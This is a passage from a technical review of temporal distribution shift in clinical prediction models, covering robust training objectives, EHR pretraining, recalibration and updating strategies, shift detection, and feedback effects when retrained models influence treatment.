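- sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 7 days

For the ventilation and sepsis predictions, the researchers left out patients who already had the outcome. The inputs were demographics, diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, laboratory tests and bedside measurements, mostly recoded as yes-or-no variables. Every model was a feedforward neural network, so differences in architecture can't explain the results. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting and averaged their performance.

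The main comparison is between three models trained with ERM. The old model was trained on records from 2008–2010, the updated model on records from 2008–2016, and the same-period model on records from 2017–2019. The models with robust objectives were trained on the same records as the updated model. All the models were tested on the same held-out patients from 2017–2019.

### Objectives that use the period of each record

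Write Rₑ(f) for the average loss of model f on patients from period e. ERM pools the periods and ignores e. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) instead minimises the loss in the worst period:

min over f of max over e of Rₑ(f).

GroupDRO training gives more weight to periods with larger losses. If the losses in three periods are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30, the next updates concentrate on the third. The loss on any mixture of the periods is a weighted average of the three losses, so it can't exceed the largest. GroupDRO therefore also guards against future data that mix past conditions in new proportions, but not against a treatment that no past period contained.

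Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the network into a representation Φ, which turns a patient's record into a list of numbers, and a final classifier w. It looks for a representation for which the same classifier is best in every period:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each period e.

This nested problem is hard to solve, so developers usually minimise

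Σₑ [ Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w∘Φ)‖² ].

If w is the best classifier for a period, the gradient there is zero, and so is the penalty. The parameter λ sets the penalty's weight.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the patterns that such methods should separate. Vasopressor drugs raise blood pressure, which should hold in any hospital. Their use is also associated with a higher death rate because doctors prescribe them to severely ill patients, but that association depends on prescribing policy. If doctors began to prescribe the drugs to less severely ill patients, the death rate among patients on vasopressors might fall from 30% in one period to 20% in the next. A classifier that used only the prescription would then need to predict 0.3 in the first period and 0.2 in the second. No single w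 is best in both, so IRM discourages a representation that relies on the prescription.

The remaining objectives try to make patients from different periods look alike to the model. Each adds λ times a distance between periods to the average loss. For periods a and b, correlation alignment (CORAL) uses

‖μₐ − μ_b‖² + ‖Cₐ − C_b‖²,

where μ is the mean of the representations in a period and C is their covariance matrix. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. With a function k that is large when two values are similar, its squared distance is

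E[k(zₐ, zₐ′)] + E[k(z_b, z_b′)] − 2E[k(zₐ, z_b)].

Here zₐ and zₐ′ are the values of z for two random patients from period a, and z_b and z_b′ are the values for two from period b. Guo and colleagues describe z as the model's prediction. The distance is zero if the predictions have the same distribution in both periods.

Adversarial matching uses a second network, which learns to identify a patient's period from the representation. The main network minimises

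R(w∘Φ) − λ · L_period,

where L_period is the second network's loss. Training thus favours representations that predict the outcome but reveal little about the period. Despite the name, this method does not perturb any inputs, unlike the adversarial training of image classifiers.

Matching does not require outcomes, so Guo and colleagues also tried it with 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. A hospital could do the same with recent admissions whose outcomes it has not yet recorded. Researchers call this unsupervised domain adaptation. Domain generalisation means training without any data from the new setting.

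### Newer data helped more than robust objectives

The old model did worst on sepsis, where it lost 0.090 of AUROC by 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). Guo and colleagues define the size of the shift as the gap between the old model and the same-period model, so this loss is best read as the AUROC that current data would have restored. Predictions of long stays also clearly worsened, while predictions of death and ventilation changed less.

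Ordinary training on 2008–2016 raised AUROC by up to 0.049 over the old model (0.041 to 0.057). The updated model was still up to 0.071 behind the same-period model (0.062 to 0.081), except on death and ventilation. If 0.090 is the largest gap between the old and same-period models for any task, the 0.049 gain and the 0.071 remaining gap must come from different tasks, because they add up to 0.120. They are therefore not evidence that the update recovered about half of the loss on sepsis.

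The robust objectives performed about as well as ordinary training on the same records. Some models were significantly better than the updated model and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. The number of unlabelled recent patients made no meaningful difference.

Their abstract gives the range of AUROC differences as −0.003 to 0.050, which is hard to interpret because the main text does not state the direction of subtraction or the task behind either number. If positive numbers were improvements, the best robust objective would have matched the largest benefit of six more years of records, which contradicts the conclusion that these methods failed. The range fits that conclusion better if positive numbers are losses, although a loss of 0.050 is not small. The 0.050 is therefore not good evidence that robust training helped.

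Poor tuning does not seem to explain why robust training failed to help. Guo and colleagues chose λ by performance on patients from 2014–2016, a period also in the training data, and mostly selected small values that had little influence on training. This procedure could miss a setting that helps only after the shift, as with Adam's ε. But larger values of λ did not improve performance on the later patients either.

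### Missed sepsis cases per 100 patients

To show what the changes would mean on a ward, Guo and colleagues imagined 100 consecutive patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. Doctors treat a patient differently if the predicted risk exceeds 10%. The table shows the results at this threshold.

| Training data | Method | Test period | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) | Alarms that are correct |
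|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | ERM | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 | 22% |
| 2008–2010 | ERM | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| 2008–2016 | ERM | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 | 22% |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabelled recent patients | Adversarial matching | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 | 22% |
| 2017–2019 | ERM | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 | 23% |

As it aged, the old model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients. The updated model raised about as many alarms as the old one (37 against 38), but eight were correct instead of six. Adversarial matching raised one fewer false alarm than the updated model, but this difference comes from rounding, since both had a specificity of 0.68.

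The same-period model ranked sepsis patients better overall but missed more cases than the updated model, because it put only 30 patients above the threshold, compared with the updated model's 37. A hospital could lower its threshold to catch more cases, but this would also cause more false alarms. The table also does not cover alerting doctors to a fixed number of patients, such as the ten at highest risk, a use that Guo and colleagues say they did not assess.

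### More records or newer records

The updated model was trained on more data than the old one, as well as newer data. Based on the patient numbers and how Guo and colleagues divided them, the old sepsis model had about 3,800 training patients and the updated model about 12,100. Some of the improvement could have come from tripling the sample, even if medicine had not changed. A model trained on 3,800 patients from 2014–2016 would have separated the two effects, but the study did not include one.

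The same-period model provides some evidence that recency mattered. For sepsis, it had a higher AUROC than the updated model despite training on about 5,000 patients, fewer than half as many, so sample size can't explain its advantage.

However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that no deployed model could be trained like the same-period model, which learned from patients treated in the same years as those it was tested on. A hospital in 2017 can learn only from patients whose outcomes it already knows. The remaining gap of up to 0.071 is therefore a rough upper limit on what more frequent retraining could have added, and any real schedule would have added less. The three-year periods also make it impossible to tell whether performance declined gradually or fell suddenly after a change in practice.

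### Why the objectives may have failed

Matching has a known weakness when the frequency of the outcome changes. About 29.8% of patients had long stays in 2008–2016, compared with 35.2% in 2017–2019, and a perfect model would predict long stays at those rates. If matching forces the model to predict long stays equally often in both periods, its error rates in the two periods must add up to at least 5.4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching failed for this reason, or because the association between inputs and outcome had changed.

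The frequency of sepsis fell only from 11.2% to 10.6%, so the failure on sepsis needs another explanation. One possible explanation is concept shift. As in the two-cell example, the older outcomes may reflect a relation that no longer held in 2017–2019.

Concept shift seems common in tabular data. It was the main cause of about half of the large accuracy drops in Liu and colleagues' study, though very few of those drops were between earlier and later data. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested two tabular models on nine datasets from existing collections. Both XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN v2, a pretrained transformer, were less accurate on datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift. However, the two groups contain different prediction tasks, so some of the difference may reflect task difficulty. The comparison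 also doesn't measure how often each kind of shift occurs.

Guo and colleagues did not measure concept shift in the Boston records and left the cause of the differences between tasks to later research. Another possible cause is their data preparation. They fitted it to the training set and removed any input recorded for fewer than 25 patients, so a drug or laboratory test introduced in 2017 would be missing from every model trained on labelled records from earlier years. The same-period model could use it and would have an advantage even if all the older inputs kept their meaning. Reweighting the older records could not remove that advantage, because they contain no data on the new drug or test.

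The number of periods is also small. A pattern may have stayed the same in three periods by chance, or because the policy behind it had not yet changed.

### The dispute over ERM

The Boston results agree with an influential claim about image classification. According to Wiles and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported in 2020 that no method they evaluated did significantly better than carefully applied ERM across a variety of datasets. Wiles and colleagues conclude that there has been progress over ERM, which seems to contradict that finding.

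The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because most of the gains in Wiles and colleagues' experiments came from pretraining and data augmentation. Domain generalisation methods, including IRM, a version of CORAL and adversarial matching, helped in some cases but were rarely much better than simple augmentation. Adversarial matching did best among these and was one of the best methods on tissue slides from an unseen hospital. On wildlife pictures from new cameras, a vision transformer and a simple neural network did best. Random colour changes, a form of augmentation, lowered performance on the slides but were essential on two sets of artificial images. Wiles and colleagues found no way to tell from the dataset alone which method would work best.

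Clinical data support a similar conclusion. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) modified hospital datasets to create known shifts. Domain generalisation methods did slightly better than ERM in some realistic scenarios, but only when the training data contained a strong misleading correlation. This setting was designed to suit such methods, so the small gain is discouraging.

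*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, by Pfohl and colleagues (2021), examines groups of patients rather than time periods. It concludes that improving on standard training for particular groups may require techniques that increase the effective sample size. GroupDRO reweights existing records but does not add new ones, which may limit how much it can help a small or unusual group.

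### Pretraining on hospital records

Pretraining helped in image classification, and several of the Boston researchers later tested it on hospital records. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, used data from Stanford's hospitals. They treated each patient's history as a sequence of days, with codes for diagnoses, tests, procedures and drugs, and trained a network to predict the next day's codes. This requires no special labels, so the network can learn from patients who are irrelevant to the final task. The largest version was trained on 382 million coded events from 1.8 million patients.

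After pretraining, they froze the network and used it to summarise each patient in 800 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict each outcome from this summary. For comparison, they trained another logistic regression on which codes and abnormal results had appeared in the patient's history. Both were trained on admissions from 2009–2012. The table shows how much AUROC declined afterwards.

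| Outcome | Later years | Pretrained representation | Recorded codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | Average of 2013–2016 and 2017–2021 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The pretrained representation gave higher AUROC in both the original and later years for every outcome except readmission, for which AUROC also declined faster. Its effect on calibration was mixed, so a hospital that acts on a fixed risk threshold would need to check the predicted probabilities before treating the slower loss of AUROC as a reason to retrain less often.

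The benefit does not seem to come from the network's structure alone. When Guo and colleagues trained the same architecture directly on each task, it did no better than the pretrained version, except in calibration on two outcomes in 2017–2021. Larger pretraining sets also improved the transformer's performance on patients from 2020–2021. But the smallest set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, so the larger sets were also newer, as the researchers note. The same problem affects the updated model in Boston.

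These gains look larger than any the robust objectives achieved in Boston, but the two studies used different hospitals, tasks and baselines. Pretraining requires records from a very large number of patients and a substantial training run. After that, the same summaries can serve many prediction tasks, and each new task needs only a small regression. The hospital can still retrain the regression or the network when newer records arrive.

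### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work gives robust objectives somewhat more credit, mainly for shifts between hospitals. Londschien and colleagues studied 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in America, Europe and China. Their method, anchor regression, penalises a model for being systematically too high or too low in any one database. For a linear model with coefficients β, it minimises

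Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + (γ − 1) · nₑ · r̄ₑ² ],

where nₑ is the number of observations in database e and r̄ₑ is the model's average error there, counting errors above and below the truth with opposite signs. If γ is 1, this is ordinary least squares. If predictions are 0.3 too low on average across 100 observations, the extra term is 9(γ − 1), so a larger γ makes the bias more expensive. In theory, a larger γ guards against larger shifts of the same kind as those between the training databases. Londschien and colleagues also built a version from decision trees, to which the theoretical guarantee does not extend.

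The models predicted the level of creatinine, a sign of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. In databases new to the models, the tree version reduced squared error by about 1% in four cases and about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine databases. In some databases, a hospital would have needed data from about twice as many of its own patients to match the improved model, even though the reduction in error was only about 1%.

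These gains depend on choosing a suitable γ, which was difficult. Leaving out one training database at a time usually led to a value between 1 and 4, which is reasonable for a similar hospital but too small for a very different one.

Evidence about shifts over time is even less favourable to matching. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained models on patients from 2012–2021 and tested them on patients admitted later. Adversarial matching barely improved on a model without adaptation, while other methods that adapt the representation did better. As in Boston, a model with access to data from the new setting did much better than the unadapted one.

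Matching can be more useful when the new data include outcomes. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) transferred sepsis models between American and Swiss databases that together held 216,536 stays. One convolutional network trained on the Boston records had an AUROC of 0.676 on Swiss patients without adaptation. The same architecture scored 0.567 when trained on 5% of the Swiss training data and 0.748 when trained on all of it.

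The best way to combine the two sources depended on the number of labelled local stays. With fewer than 8,000, retraining the imported model on local data worked best. Between 8,000 and 32,000, CORAL and MMD gave the most reliable gains, raising AUROC by 3–8% over retraining and fine-tuning. With more than 32,000, training on local data alone or on both sources together generally did at least as well. These methods used local patients' outcomes, whereas Guo and colleagues matched only unlabelled patients in Boston, so the two results are compatible. The Swiss and American records also come from different hospitals and countries, so the gains may not carry over to later years at a single hospital.

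Londschien and colleagues likewise found that external records become less valuable as local ones accumulate. With very few local patients, the imported model worked best unchanged. With more, refitting it worked better, and with enough, a hospital could ignore the external data. For creatinine at the Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients did as well as one based on six large databases of mostly adult patients.

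## Hospital risk models over the years: recalibration, updating and feedback

In Boston, training on newer records helped more than robust objectives did. A hospital can use newer records to refit the whole model, or it can adjust only the predicted risks and leave the rest of the model alone. Which it needs depends on how the model's performance has changed over time, and the longest record of such changes comes from the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

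### Kidney-injury models at the veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which inpatients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained the models on admissions from 2003, using common regression and machine learning methods, and tested them on each of the next nine years without updating them.

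*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with c-statistics (also called AUROCs) of roughly 0.75 throughout. Over the same years, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk.

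The random forest and the neural network drifted least. Their overestimation stayed small and stable, while the regression models' overestimation grew. Davis and colleagues linked this growth mainly to the falling rate of injury. The differences between model types appeared when the associations between the inputs and the outcome changed.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, repeated the design for death within 30 days, with models trained on admissions from 2006 and tested on those from 2007 to 2013. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers both outcomes, reports less drift for the random forest and the neural network than for the regressions, except that logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of its coefficients drifted about as little as the random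 forest on mortality. For mortality, a simple change to the training objective therefore limited drift roughly as well as a more complex model did.

The mortality models that drifted less were also less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. One possible reason is that a simple regression can be right on average without being right for each kind of patient. Suppose it overestimates the risk for 80-year-olds and underestimates it for 50-year-olds, and the errors cancel in the training data. If the hospital later admits more 80-year-olds, the errors no longer cancel. A model flexible enough to fit both groups avoids this problem, but its predictions would still become too high if the rate of injury fell across all patients.

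Other clinical data do not show the same advantage for complex models. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. In another study it covers, a random forest had a slope of 1.41. The review attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting usually makes predictions too extreme, which gives a slope below 1. Model type evidently affects how calibration changes over time, but no type has been reliably best across hospitals and outcomes.

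### Recalibration with two numbers

The usual way to recalibrate a model is to fit a small regression on top of its predictions:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p).

Here p is the model's prediction, p′ is the corrected one and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds. The hospital estimates a and b from recent patients whose outcomes it knows. The term a corrects predictions that are consistently too high or too low, and a value of b below 1 makes overly extreme predictions more moderate.

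The fall in kidney injuries from 7.7% to 6.2% is a change in log-odds of

ln(0.062/0.938) − ln(0.077/0.923) = −2.72 + 2.48 ≈ −0.23.

A prediction of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 0.23 gives −1.62, or a probability of about 16.5%. The table shows the same correction for other predictions. Its last column uses b = 0.71, the calibration slope that Kopanitsa's intensive-care model had reached, and a = 0 for simplicity.

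| Original prediction | a = −0.23, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| 50% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 72.8% |

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Recalibration therefore can't repair a ranking that has deteriorated. If the relation between one laboratory value and the outcome has changed, two patients with the same old prediction may now have different risks, and no choice of a and b can give them different predictions.

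The value −0.23 is also only a first estimate for the veterans' hospitals, because it assumes that the average prediction stayed at 7.7%. As Van Calster and colleagues note, patients were older by the end of the study and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. If these changes raised the models' predictions while the true rate fell, the models needed a larger correction.

Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Predictions may have risen because better care made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. The gap between observed and predicted mortality grew from about −0.33 to −1.05 in log-odds, and the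 rise in predictions accounted for slightly less than half of that growth. A correction of −1.05 lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 8%. AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

### Calibration drift and decisions

An error in the predicted risk matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose doctors act when the risk of kidney injury exceeds 10%. After a correction of −0.23, only patients whose original prediction was above 12.3% still exceed that threshold, so recalibration changes the decision only for patients with original predictions between 10% and 12.3%.

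Decision curve analysis measures the effect with a quantity called net benefit. For N patients and a threshold t, it is

TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of correct alarms and FP the number of false ones. A threshold of 10% implies that one correct alarm is worth nine false ones. Suppose the uncorrected model raises 45 correct and 250 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and the corrected model 43 and 230. Net benefit rises from 0.0172 to 0.0174, which is equivalent to one more correct alarm for every 4,500 patients. A ward that acts on a threshold close to most patients' predicted risk, or a model as far off as EuroSCORE, would see a much larger effect.

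Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained transformers to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals (about 190,000 and 181,000 cases) and tested them on later years up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, though not for kidney injury, but net benefit did not differ significantly at the thresholds of interest. The number of alerts did not surge during the COVID-19 pandemic.

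These models had only two to four years to become outdated, compared with nine for those at the veterans' hospitals. Delirium and sepsis each affected only 1–2% of patients, so the tests could have missed a modest loss of net benefit. Still, the result is a reason to measure the effect on decisions before updating a model.

### Choosing between recalibration and refitting

Changing only a requires the least data. Changing both a and b requires somewhat more, and refitting every coefficient requires the most. Statistical theory shows how quickly the demand grows. With n patients and an event rate p, the standard error of a is at least about

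1 / √(n · p · (1 − p)).

At an injury rate of 6.2%, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.13 for 1,000 patients and 0.04 for 10,000. A hospital with 1,000 recent patients can therefore barely distinguish a shift of 0.23 from chance, even though it is estimating only one number. If it refits a regression with 90 inputs on the same patients, it must estimate 91 numbers from about 62 injuries, and the new estimation errors can easily be larger than the old model's errors.

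Vergouwe (2017) describes a procedure for choosing among these updates in logistic regression. The procedure tests whether a fully refitted model fits the recent patients significantly better than the original model, then a version with a new intercept, and then a version with a new intercept and slope. The hospital adopts the first of these three that the refitted model does not significantly improve on. If the refitted model fits significantly better than all three, the hospital adopts the refitted model.

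Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that also works for models without regression coefficients, such as random forests. It weighs each update's simplicity against its accuracy and allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. They tried it on simulated patients with a known kind of shift.

| Simulated change | Update that the test usually selected |
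|---|---|
| None | None |
| Different mix of patients | None, or modest recalibration |
| Different rate of the outcome | New intercept |
| Different association between inputs and outcome | Full refit |

The selected updates calibrated the models at least as well as more complex ones did, and the selections agree with the earlier two-cell example. But on two real models from the veterans' hospitals, small samples led the test to select simpler updates than later performance would have justified. A cautious test avoids damage from noisy refits, but it also reacts late.

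Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, compared three policies: never updating, refitting fully every year, and updating as the test indicated. The test mostly indicated occasional recalibration, and this gave better-calibrated predictions than either of the other policies. For a hospital that cares mainly about calibration, this is probably the most useful result in the series, because the best policy also took less work than a yearly refit.

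*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the older regression procedure to survival after lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. The table shows how many times the procedure selected each update, depending on how often it was run.

| Time between checks | No update | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
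| 6 months | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 months | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The procedure left the model unchanged in half of the quarterly checks and 7 of the 12 six-monthly checks, but in only a third of the yearly and two-yearly checks, perhaps because more drift had built up and more patients were available to detect it with. This pattern is only suggestive, since there were just six yearly checks and three two-yearly ones.

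Refitting is easier to justify when a model has become worse at ranking patients by risk. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, studied kidney injury among 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. They trained boosted decision trees on data from 2010 and 2011, then compared them in each later year with trees fitted to 80% of that year's patients. The refitted trees' AUROC was up to 0.051 higher, and the gap grew roughly linearly over time. A hospital should expect a somewhat smaller gain, because the refitted trees, like the same-period model in Boston, were trained on patients treated in the same year as the test patients.

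Zhang and colleagues then adapted the old trees to the new year's patients, fitted a second set of trees to those patients alone, and combined the two predictions, using a logistic regression to weight them. The combination did better than the refitted trees in every comparison. This is plausible because, with 28,306 inputs, one year of patients provides little information about the rarer inputs, and discarding the old model loses the information about them from earlier patients.

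The Kansas records also show that drift can depend on which outcome a model predicts. The share of patients with any kidney injury fell from 16.9% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2017, a larger change in log-odds than at the veterans' hospitals. Over the same period, the share with the most severe stage went from 1.0% to 1.1%. Applying the correction for any injury to a model of severe injury would have made its predictions too low.

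### Continual updating

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, argue that hospitals should treat updating as a permanent service. They contrast EuroSCORE, whose second version came 13 years after the first, with QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk that its makers update every year. They also point out that even a newly fitted model starts out of date. If the rate of an outcome changes steadily over five years of training data, the model matches the middle of that period. At the pace of change in the veterans' hospitals, about 0.026 in log-odds per year, its predictions would be about 0.065 in log-odds too high on the first day.

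One remedy is to give older records less weight. If each year's records count for 0.8 times as much as the following year's, five-year-old records have a weight of 0.33. Another is to fit the model to all the records and then recalibrate it on the most recent ones. This uses the large sample to estimate the many coefficients and the small one only to adjust the overall level of risk. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled rule for how fast to discount old data, and that a model that changes daily has no fixed version to validate.

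Tanner (2024) tested two such systems on a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis. Over ten years of updating, both gave better calibration and discrimination than a model left unchanged. Treatment for cystic fibrosis has improved greatly, so this setting favours updating.

### Updates triggered by detected shift in Toronto

All these methods work only once outcomes are known. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, tried to detect shifts without them. They used records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model, a recurrent neural network, used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict once a day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010–2018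 and simulated its deployment from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19.

The shift detector first runs each patient's record through a trained model, which reduces 91 inputs to a predicted risk. It then compares the predicted risks of recent patients with those of earlier patients, using maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that the Boston researchers used as a training penalty. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the detector signals a shift. In the simulated deployment, it used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

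A model's outputs can reveal a change in outcomes. Suppose a model flags 70% of patients who will die and 10% of the others. If 5% of patients die, it flags 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13% of all patients. If the death rate doubles and patients in each group otherwise look the same as before, it flags 16%. The hospital can see this increase on the day it makes the predictions, before it knows who has died.

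But the detector can only pick up changes that appear in the inputs. If treatment improves and fewer patients of the same kinds come to harm, the model's outputs stay the same and the detector raises no alarm. Falling risk among similar patients was a large part of the problem with EuroSCORE. Detection without labels can therefore speed up the response to some shifts, but it can't replace checks against real outcomes.

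The Toronto results also show that notable events don't always lead to a detected shift. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It found shifts at another hospital after changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests, and for respiratory patients those shifts came with a fall of 0.12 in AUROC. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it found one for April 2020. It also detected a shift when a model was moved from community to academic hospitals, but not when one was moved from academic to community hospitals.

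Subasri and colleagues found that updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best triggered version updated every 120 days, used the previous 60 days of data to allow for delays in recording outcomes, and tested for shift on 1,000 hospital stays. Training for longer made the network overfit the new patients and lose what it had learned from earlier ones. The comparison may partly reflect frequency, because the best triggered version updated much less often than any of the fixed schedules. The researchers also seem to have chosen these settings on the same 18 months they used to measure the benefit, which would overstate what a hospital could expect.

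The study reports that triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic, which is implausible. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have to have scored 0.56 or less, close to guessing. Yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups described in the article, and the detector found no overall shift for the pandemic. An error in the number or its unit seems more likely than a real gain of that size. The study is some evidence that updating helped, but gives no usable estimate of how much.

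### How successful treatment distorts later training data

All the evidence so far rests on the assumption that newer records are a better guide to the future than older ones. This assumption can fail once doctors act on a model's predictions. Suppose patients with certain signs have a 40% risk of dying without extra treatment and a 20% risk with it, and the model raises an alarm when the predicted risk is above 30%. After each period, the hospital retrains the model on that period's records alone.

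| Period | Predicted risk | Alarm and extra treatment | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 (after retraining) | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 (after retraining again) | 40% | Yes | 20% |

The original model predicted the danger correctly, but because its alarms worked, the records from period 1 make these patients look safer than they are. The retrained model therefore no longer triggers the alarms that were saving them. Ordinary validation would not catch this error in advance, because the retrained model looks perfectly calibrated on held-out records from period 1, where it predicts a 20% risk of death and 20% of the patients died.

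Recalibration has the same weakness. If the fall from 7.7% to 6.2% had come from doctors responding to a model's alarms, lowering every prediction to match would have withdrawn some of the care that caused the fall. The veterans' study followed its models on past records, so the fall had other causes. But when a model is in use, a hospital can't tell from the event rate alone whether patients have become healthier or the alarms are working.

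Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem in general in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When a risk score drives interventions, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. A new model fitted to those outcomes estimates patients' risk with the old score's interventions in place, so it becomes miscalibrated when it replaces that score. In the example, 20% is the correct risk only while the old alarms continue, so it is the wrong figure to use when deciding whether to raise an alarm.

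Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two American health systems to simulate how models deteriorate when staff act on their predictions of death and acute kidney injury. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%. If a model's specificity started at 70% and fell by a fifth, to 56%, false alarms among 900 survivors would rise from 270 to 396.

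A hospital can also contaminate the training data for one model by deploying another, even if different companies supply them. In a second scenario, the hospital first introduced a model for kidney injury and later trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. The mortality model lost 8–15% of its specificity because the first model's alarms had saved some patients with failing kidneys. When the hospital ran both models at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1–28%.

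These losses are simulated, and their size depends on how often staff follow the alarms and how well the treatment works. If staff ignore a model, its predictions don't affect the data it is later retrained on. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers advise simulating the updating strategy at each hospital before using it there, and recording how and when predictions influence care. Without such a record, nobody can later tell which patients survived because of an alarm.

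Feedback can also push predictions upwards. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers doctors who change their decisions in response to an imperfect model, which changes the frequency of outcomes in later records. Suppose the outcome is a diagnosis that a doctor enters, and the model raises false alarms for 100 of 1,000 patients without the disease. If doctors accept half of these alarms, the records gain 50 false cases. A model retrained on these records learns to repeat its own mistakes. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) warns that updates can amplify errors unless developers work to prevent it. Outcomes such as death do not depend on a doctor's opinion, so they avoid this form of feedback, but they are the most exposed to the effect of successful treatment.

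Each remedy has a drawback. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment into clinical practice* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing potentially confounded outcomes from the training data may reduce the bias. In the example above, this would exclude the patients who received extra treatment. But those are nearly all the patients with the dangerous signs, so the retrained model would have few such patients to learn from and would depend on older records for that group. A hospital could instead withhold alarms from a small random group to keep a sample that the alarms haven't affected, which is hard to justify if it believes the alarms save lives. It could also add the treatment to the model and predict what would happen without it, but this works only if the records show why some patients received treatment and others did not.

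### Rules for changing a model in use

Updates also affect the people who rely on a model. After the correction of −0.23, a doctor would see a risk of 16.5% for a patient whose record, unchanged, gave 20% the day before. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of understanding how an update has changed a model. Two new numbers in a recalibration formula are easy to explain to ward staff, but a refitted neural network may change thousands of predictions in ways that even its developers can't summarise.

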